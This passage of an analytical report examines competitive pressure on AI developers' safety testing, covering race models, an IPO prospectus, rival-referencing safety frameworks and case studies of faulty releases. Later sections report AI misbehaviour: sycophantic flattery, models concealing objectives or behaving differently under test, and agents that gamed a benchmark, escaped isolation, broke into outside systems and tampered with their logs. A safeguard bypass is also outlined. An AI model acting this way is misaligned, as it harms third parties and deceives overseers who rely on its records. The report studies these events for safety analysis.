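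Racing also hurts the teams that race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams, full enmity and public abilities, each team's expected payoff is 0.29 when μ = 2, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

The model has one finish line, but language-model developers may never reach one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two newer theoretical studies of AI races that can go on indefinitely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry with fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, which agrees with most of the results from Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough.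 Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace.

That last result seems to contradict the finding that information is dangerous. The results probably differ because of whether firms can respond to each other over time. In a single race with no agreements, knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to take risks. But if each firm holds back only as long as the other does, each must be able to see what the other is doing. It also matters what firms publish, since knowing how long a model was tested helps rivals trust each other, while knowing how capable an unreleased model is may make them realize they are behind.

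*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to race into three parts: preferring gains now to gains later, ignoring harm to others, and trying to beat a rival. In the two-developer example above, the last two account for the gaps between 14.8, 5.5 and 2.8 weeks.

### When developers can cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that make a company more likely to keep up its safety work in a race: it trusts its rival to do the same, both gain a lot if they cooperate, it loses little by being careful alone, it gains little by exploiting a careful rival, and both lose a lot if neither is careful.

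In the game above, the short test earns A $39m more even if A is certain that B will test for longer, so trust alone is not enough and the payoffs have to change. Suppose buyers can compare the two developers, and the one that tests less than its rival loses $50m in sales. If both test briefly, buyers see no difference and neither loses sales. A developer that tests briefly while its rival tests for longer now earns $750m, less than the $761m it would earn by also testing for longer, so neither wants to be the first to cut its testing. But if both already test briefly, neither wants to be the first to test for longer. The outcome now depends on trust, because a developer will choose the longer test if it thinks its rival is at least 77% likely to do the same.

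This kind of cooperation would leave developers free to compete on price and quality. Askell and colleagues note that companies in a price war also face a collective action problem, in which each would gain if all held back, but the public benefits when they fail to cooperate. They also mention that nuclear power companies inspect one another through a joint institute. This scheme has generally worked better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

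Their whole analysis assumes that being first is worth at least a moderate amount, and they admit this may be wrong. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and knows more about what customers want and what regulators will demand. If these advantages are large, c is small and there is little reason to race.

### An experiment with 338 people

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants to play rival companies in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The game resembles an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (2019). In that model, precautions cost money and slow a team down, and a team's risk of a setback grows with the share of rounds in which it skips them.

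In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more, 2.4 units rather than 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could then lose everything from the game in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

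The prize was so much larger than the payments per round that the maximum risk should have mattered a great deal. In a game of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between the 10% group and the others was statistically significant, but the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

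The opponent's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to the next, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned beforehand, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

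The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. In some analyses, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, mainly after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. The statistical significance of this result depended on whether the analysis accounted for each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, the estimate was that players who were behind chose Unsafe less often.

A more basic limit is that every participant had a rival. Without a group that worked alone, the experiment can show how people respond to a competitor's moves, but not that competition made anyone less careful. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game left out harm to others. A rate of about 56% is close to what random choices would produce. All participants had passed a comprehension test, but the computer model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to the data matched best when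 it assumed a lot of random behaviour. The results make the theory somewhat more plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how many weeks of testing are lost when a developer has a rival.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also raise D, the developer's own cost of failure, because customers harmed by a faulty product can switch to a rival. For a fixed λ, the best testing time in the release-date formula depends only on the ratio of D to c, the cost of waiting. If a rival's arrival doubles both, the best testing time stays at 5.5 weeks. If it doubles c and triples D, the time rises to 7.2 weeks. Competition shortens testing only when it raises c by a larger factor than it raises D.

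Competition is more likely to lengthen testing if buyers can tell a well-tested product from a poorly tested one. Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers of AI can, because judging a complex model is hard even for experts. Buyers can wait to see which models fail, but someone will already have been harmed by the failures. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that buyers discover a team's neglect of safety and refuse its product, leaving it with no benefit. Using the experiment's payments per round and ignoring the final prize, that chance would have to exceed 58% before Unsafe earned less than Safe against a Safe opponent. Published test results and outside evaluators can raise the chance of discovery if buyers take notice of them.

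Liability has a similar effect if injured people can prove what caused the harm and the developer can afford to pay. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers together make them bear more of the cost of their failures. Such regulation sets a minimum level of safety that no competitor can profitably undercut.

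A developer's concern for its reputation protects the public best against failures that people notice and can trace to one product. A bank that loses money because a model misread its loan files knows which developer to blame and can switch to another. But if a criminal uses a model to write a convincing scam, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, and the developer may lose no customers.

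## How do revenue, investors and rivals' conduct shape developers' safety decisions?

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. American law requires this document, which describes a company's finances and the risks to its investors. Anthropic's prospectus gives real figures for some of the pressures for which theorists usually have to invent numbers.

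Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing deal with risks, from ordinary business trouble to catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Shareholders can sue a company for hiding a risk but have little ground to complain about one it disclosed, so lawyers limit liability by listing almost anything that could go wrong, and they seldom estimate how likely it is. A warning that tests may fail to keep up with new models is therefore weak evidence that they have failed to do so. Statements of fact, such as how much revenue came from which models, deserve more trust because investors can sue over false ones.

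### Revenue from new models

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7bn in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6bn in the second and $16.8bn in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. In a draft that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic said that new models drive customers' use of its products and therefore its revenue. The company regards a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying among the leaders, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

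The 80% figure overstates what Anthropic would lose by waiting. Many customers who switch to a new model at release would otherwise have kept paying for the old one for a few more weeks. Anthropic also releases models so often that several are less than six months old at any time. Still, Anthropic took in about $1.3bn a week in the third quarter, so if holding back a model cost it only 2% of sales, the delay would cost $26m a week, not counting any customers who left for good.

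Customers have many alternatives. Yeni Safak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. If rivals keep their schedules, a developer that adds four weeks of outside testing loses nearly a quarter of that lead. Prices are also falling. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic reduced the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

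Many buyers evidently pay for quality rather than choose the cheapest model. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, downloadable models processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, yet nearly two-thirds of the money spent there still went to Anthropic. If buyers also pay for reliability, a hasty release can lose sales as well as win them.

### Computing power paid for in advance

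By Yeni Safak's count, Anthropic has committed since late 2025 to pay at least $417bn for chips and servers, and contracts that are still being planned or can be cancelled could nearly double that total. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that, under two of these agreements, Anthropic will spend at least $110bn with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5bn with SpaceXAI by 2029. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the promised capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1bn a month. That is $9.3bn a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

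Most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage. Its revenue can therefore drop while many of its infrastructure costs stay the same, and slower growth than it expected could raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Fixed costs also make each lost sale more expensive. Suppose serving a customer who pays $1 takes 40 cents' worth of computing. A developer that rents its chips by the hour loses 60 cents when that customer goes elsewhere, because it can stop paying for the chips. A developer already committed to paying for them loses the whole dollar, unless it can use them for something else, such as training. In the release-date model, this larger loss raises the cost of delay and shortens the best testing time.

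None of this forces Anthropic to hurry in any particular week, because it has plenty of money. Understanding AI notes that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter and that only two non-bank companies held more cash at the end of June. The pressure comes from the contracts. To earn back the spending, Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars within the next few years, and its quarterly growth has already slowed from 145% to 45%. A manager who has to explain that slowdown may find it hard to argue for another month of tests.

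### What investors can decide

Ordinary shareholders cannot order Anthropic to release its models faster. The seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and a separate trust will appoint a majority of the board, according to a Register article quoted in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*. But investors decide what the shares are worth and on what terms the company can raise more money. Yeni Safak puts Anthropic's valuation at $2 trillion in mid-August and roughly $1.5 trillion by the time of the filing.

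Valuations in this industry can change with each release, and some of the analysts and experts whom Wang and Soni cite doubt that any leading developer would slow down and risk handing rivals an advantage. Anthropic's conduct gives their doubt some support. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace the development of frontier models, and ten days later the company released a new version of Opus. The release broke no promise, because he had asked developers to coordinate, but it suggests that Anthropic will not hold back much by itself.

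The warnings in the prospectus don't seem to have deterred investors. Ingram (2026) reports in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, the day before trading began on 19 November. Investors may have seen the warnings as routine legal language. They also risk less than the public does, since they can lose only what they paid for their shares.

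Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports Anthropic’s warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, victims would bear much of the damage themselves. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing barely covers the risks to everyone other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

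Anthropic has also turned down business on principle. It refused to give the US military permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic has fought the designation in court, although it tells investors that the dispute could make customers delay or cancel purchases. The dispute concerns how a customer may use a model rather than how long Anthropic tests one, but it suggests that a developer will not always choose revenue over its own restrictions.

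### Safety's share of the computing

Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research. Wang and Soni report that the company called this work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Earlier in September, Anthropic had reported that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July.

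The 6% figure covers only research computing, not the computing that serves customers. It is also a poor measure of work that depends on people, such as laboratory trials with novices or long conversations between a model and a biologist. A single week may be atypical, because a developer does much of its testing just before a release. A falling share would not necessarily mean less safety work either. If a developer tripled its research computing while safety's share fell from 12% to 6%, safety researchers would have 50% more computing than before. Judging whether competition displaces safety work would require regular figures from several developers, all using the same definition.

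The remark about returns is more useful for understanding how a developer divides its budget. Anthropic can measure a new model's revenue within weeks, but it cannot observe the accidents that better tests prevented or know how many customers chose it because they trusted it. When a safety team and a product team ask for the same chips, the product team will therefore usually have stronger figures to support its request. Anthropic says it believes the market will reward safe systems, and it courts business customers partly on that basis. But according to Yeni Safak, it acknowledges that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

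### When development outruns evaluation

Anthropic's models increasingly help to build their successors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". If models speed up development but evaluation still depends on human judgement, a testing period of the same length would have to cover a larger jump in ability each time, so the testing would be less thorough.

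Models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research. According to Nolan, the company warns that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developer did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic expects this may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. More time for testing helps little if a model can detect that it is being tested and changes its behavior in response.

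Some problems will be found only after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may then have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense". That expense gives a developer a financial reason to test thoroughly, but only for failures it expects to discover and pay for.

Most of these statements are about what could happen. In an amended filing in November, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not always immediately noticed when its development sped up significantly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays the news from TechCrunch. The company said it might soon reach its own internal threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI, though it had not found that any current model had crossed it. The admission is better evidence than the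 warnings because it describes something that has already happened. A developer that notices an acceleration late will probably also be late in giving its testers more people and time.

### Evaluators who depend on an invitation

Investors have a legal right to a list of Anthropic's risks, but external evaluators mostly have no legal right to examine its models, so they depend on the company for access.

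This lets a developer influence evaluators without asking them to change a critical report. It can invite someone else next time, or offer one week instead of three, without explaining why. An evaluator who expects that may soften a sentence or avoid a test that could embarrass the developer, even if nobody has pressured them. Many evaluators also believe their work reduces the danger, so losing access seems worse to them than being a little more tactful. Lawrence Chan's remark about staying on developers' good side describes this position, but such self-censorship leaves few traces, and nobody has measured how common it is.

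Evaluators have sometimes shown independence, as METR did when it reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and Apollo Research did when it withheld a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Developers also need evaluators who are willing to object, because a bank or a regulator has little use for approval from one that never does. This need gives evaluators bargaining power, but mainly the few well-known ones. A small evaluator that hopes for a second contract has much less.

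In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training instead of receiving a near-final version a week before launch, but they would also rely on the developer for workspace, data and continued access. Whether the arrangement makes evaluators more independent will depend mainly on who can dismiss them and whether they may publish without permission.

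### Safety frameworks that refer to rivals

Rivals can also influence safety decisions through a developer's written policy. This usually happens when the policy considers marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. Many baselines are sensible, such as what people could do without any AI model or with the developer's previous one. Some developers also use competitors' models as the baseline.

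In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues). The paper found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks and that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models. The table gives the versions GovAI examined.

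| Developer | Version | Role of rivals' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its protections if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its protections if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. The change must not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the rival. |
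| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust its security levels if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities. |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if a given catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download. |
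| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

These provisions had spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision in their first frameworks, but both added one in 2025. Google DeepMind later removed a line under which its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it kept narrower references to rivals.

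There is a reasonable argument for clauses that let developers lower their protections when a rival's model lacks them. If a criminal can get the same help from the rival's model, strict protections on yours prevent little harm, and they cost money and annoy legitimate customers. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They describe what the policies permit and give no example of a developer lowering its protections under one of these clauses.

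### What a developer would have to establish

Before lowering its protections, a developer has to know that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 while it was still working out whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on incomplete or exaggerated announcements and benchmark scores. One company's inflated claims can therefore give another a reason to lower its protections. Developers can reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

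The developer must then show that the rival's protections are weaker. This is difficult because companies keep some protections secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider observing only a model's behavior may miss others. Two companies can also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own protections work, which makes any comparison with a rival's unreliable.

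Even with perfect information about the rival, the developer still has to show that relaxing its own protections would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For deliberate misuse, the increase may be small if attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining it with another. Those conditions often don't hold. An attacker may know only the famous model, or find a downloadable one too hard to set up. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone.

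The argument is much weaker for accidents, because harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and causes 5 serious incidents per million, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. A more careful developer has 100 million users and causes 1 per million. The table shows what happens if the careful developer relaxes its standards, or keeps them but loses customers.

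| Developer's choice | Developer's incidents | Rival's incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays strict and keeps its users | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Relaxes to the rival's level | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Relaxes, but stays slightly stricter at 4 per million | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Stays strict and loses 20 million users to the rival | 80 | 150 | 230 |
| Stays strict and loses every user to the rival | 0 | 550 | 550 |

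Matching the rival raises total incidents from 150 to 550. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival would permit the third row, where incidents still triple, although its separate condition on overall risk should rule that out. The last two rows address a common defence of matching rivals, that customers will otherwise leave for a worse product. Some would, but each user who stays is still safer, and the developer would have to lose all its users before staying strict caused as many incidents as relaxing. In this example, relaxing protects the developer's own revenue.

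Models that might escape human control raise a similar problem. If each model independently carries a 1% chance of disaster, two models carry a chance of almost 2%. The risk could be higher if escaped models exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

Developers can also raise the total risk without any of them making a large mistake. If ten decisions each raise the total by 5%, the risk ends up 63% higher, though each company can call its own share small. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster route, in which one careless company gives several others grounds to lower their protections at once. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the rival offers some protection. If two developers both made that promise, neither could use the other as an excuse to keep lowering its protections. But both could still lower them towards the level of a third company that had promised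 nothing.

Courts might make these clauses less attractive. A developer that recognised a danger, protected against it and then withdrew the protection could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the harm. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure there, yet courts in some countries would still hold every mine liable.

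### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

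Anthropic could invoke the 2025 clause only if a rival had weaker protections than its own. Under the new policy, even a careful rival close behind would be a reason to carry on, although the two might well have been able to pause together if that rival had a similar policy.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its safety measures could let less constrained competitors get ahead. NDTV Profit reports that the company also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic cannot remove alone. If so, a pause by one careful developer might mostly shift customers and influence to less careful ones. This resembles the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which the strongest team can be only as careful as its lead allows.

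A pledge that applies only to a company with a significant lead will seldom apply to anyone if, as Yeni Safak reports, no developer leads the market for long. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and it has a financial interest in the answer. The old pledge had a different weakness, because the company that made it could withdraw it, and did so once rivals had made it commercially harder to keep. Openly withdrawing a promise is at least better than quietly ignoring it, because adopters and governments then know not to rely on it.

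OpenAI paused some of its training that summer without any law requiring it, so Transformer's headline about the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was premature. In its amended filing, Anthropic said it was considering another update to the policy, this time to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. According to UA.News, the company does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight.

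## What do short or badly run tests miss?

Extra weeks of testing are worthwhile only if they find faults that a shorter test would have missed. Several developers have published accounts of faulty releases. In some of these cases, more time would probably have helped. In others, the developer ran the wrong tests, discounted a warning, or tested the model under conditions that let it do harm.

### What testers found after two months

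GPT-4 provides the best evidence for long tests. Windows Central relays the account of a person familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI's testers discovered dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. Testing lasted six months, so OpenAI still had about four months to respond.

A short test would probably have missed these faults. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a fault, and the chance of finding it is the same every week. A one-week test would catch it 12% of the time, a three-week test 31% and a six-month test 96%.

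The account comes from one anonymous person and doesn't identify the capabilities. Developers have automated much of their testing since then, so a fault that took two months to find in GPT-4 might now take days. But current models can do far more than GPT-4 could, so testers have more to look for.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over 24 and 25 April 2025. The model was too eager to please, which researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

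The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

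Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and personality, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experts chatted with the model, and a small number of customers tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The automated results generally looked good and the customers liked the model. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the customers' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

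Accounts differ on how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management approved it to prioritise engagement. In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that customers in the trial were more likely to return daily. In both accounts, OpenAI gave favourable usage figures more weight than the judgement of people who had spent time with the model.

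A longer A/B test would probably have made the sycophancy worse, because the test measured what customers liked and more weeks would have produced more evidence that people enjoy flattery. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build a test for sycophancy. The company had reason to build one much earlier, since its published rules for model behaviour have an entire section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025). Even the March version that OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder.

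OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour that it could not measure precisely, even when A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model had become worse at staying within its instructions and more willing to mislead users about its actions, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

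### Testing one version and shipping another

The Decoder reported that OpenAI has defended testing checkpoints by saying they are nearly identical to the final models. That is less reassuring after the GPT-4o update, in which changes that seemed harmless separately caused a fault when combined. Changes outside the model can also cause problems.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model:

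| Change | What Anthropic's tests had shown | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Slightly worse answers, much less waiting | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity | No fault, but a bug made the tool delete it again at every turn | 26 March to 10 April |
| An instruction to write briefly | No decline | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic had spent "multiple weeks" testing the instruction to write briefly, longer than some outside evaluators get to test an entire model. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance.

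Small declines like this are hard to separate from chance. Suppose a model passes 70% of 500 programming tasks. If a developer runs the whole set twice without changing anything, the two scores will typically differ by about 3 percentage points. The developer would need nearly 1,900 tasks to shrink that typical difference to 1.5 points, half the size of a real 3-point drop. Running the same narrow tests for another month wouldn't help if none of them included the kind of task the model had become worse at.

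The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Many employees were also using a version built for testing new features rather than the one customers had.

InfoQ (2026) concludes that Anthropic's testing failed to catch any of the three problems. That is a little unfair to say about the reduced reasoning, because Anthropic knew answers would get slightly worse and decided the shorter wait was worth it. Many customers disagreed. One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of tests for every change to the instructions, and release riskier changes gradually.

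xAI's chatbot Grok had a more serious failure in July 2025, when it called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. xAI blamed an update that had accidentally brought back old instructions, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI removed the old code and published the new instructions. A month of tests on the underlying model would not have revealed this fault, but an hour with the finished chatbot might have.

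### What careful preparation still missed

Anthropic seems to have prepared carefully for the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards against misuse for hacking by moving staff from other teams. It also set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Yet by 12 June the US government knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round the safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

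The government placed export controls on the model that day. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor because weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in making this marginal-risk argument, although it says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

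If Amazon's researchers had had access to the safeguarded model before release, a few more days of testing might have been enough to find the bypass. They probably brought a different approach, which Anthropic's own staff might not have tried even with another month. Anthropic thinks that no model can be made fully resistant to such bypasses, so some would have remained. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

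The suspension lasted 19 days, so a developer that saves a week by limiting outside tests can lose much more time later, even over a fault it considers small.

### Faults that appear only in wide use

Some faults are too rare for any practical test to catch. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a reply. When the GPT-4o update went out, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, the model would give about 5,000 dangerous replies a week.

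Other faults are common, but only among certain users. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, OpenAI found that its models were mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which training had rewarded playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in its responses as in others. The habit then spread to responses without the personality.

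The goblin habit was harmless, but it shows how a fault can outlast the model it started in. OpenAI noticed the habit in November and did not find it especially alarming. The company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when training of GPT-5.5 had already begun. GPT-5.5 inherited the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool to suppress it. A longer test just before the release of GPT-5.5 would have come too late to keep the habit out of training, so OpenAI would have needed to investigate earlier or leave more time between models.

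### Models that reason about the test

Extra time also helps little if a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use.

OpenAI found a related problem in the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It calls the problem metagaming, which is when a model reasons explicitly about how its training or test works in order to get a higher score. The agents were working on a set of hacking tasks, and some had found the benchmark's paper and code online. They concluded from these that a correct answer might not count unless they had reached it by the intended method. Most had already got the correct answer by cheating. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records and found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish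 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also tampered with the logs of their actions.

The agents gained nothing from this, because OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check the method. But the episode shows that agents can act on what they infer about a test, including by altering the evidence a tester would use. It doesn't show how often models behave well only because they have recognised a test. To measure that, testers need situations that a model cannot distinguish from real work, and these get harder to build as models get better at noticing small clues.

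Reading a model's written reasoning can help. METR and Redwood could establish the agents' motives because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning. This works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

A model's behaviour also depends on the software and instructions it runs with. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in a test OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Testing the model without them may therefore exaggerate the danger to ordinary customers. But tests of the finished product can miss what the model would do if a thief or the developer's own staff ran it without those additions.

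### When the test itself does harm

OpenAI ran the July tests to find out what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. It therefore tested them without all the protections of its public products, and isolated the agents from the internet instead. But the agents found a way to communicate with one another, got online and broke into systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and other services.

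An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack. Keeping it from customers did not protect Hugging Face. A longer testing window would not have helped either, because the agents did the damage during testing.

Extensive testing contributed to the breach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents behind the incident also used very large amounts of reasoning, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer. AISI's results showed that larger budgets reveal abilities a short test misses, but larger budgets also give an agent more opportunities to break out. A thorough test of hacking skills therefore needs stronger isolation than a quick one.

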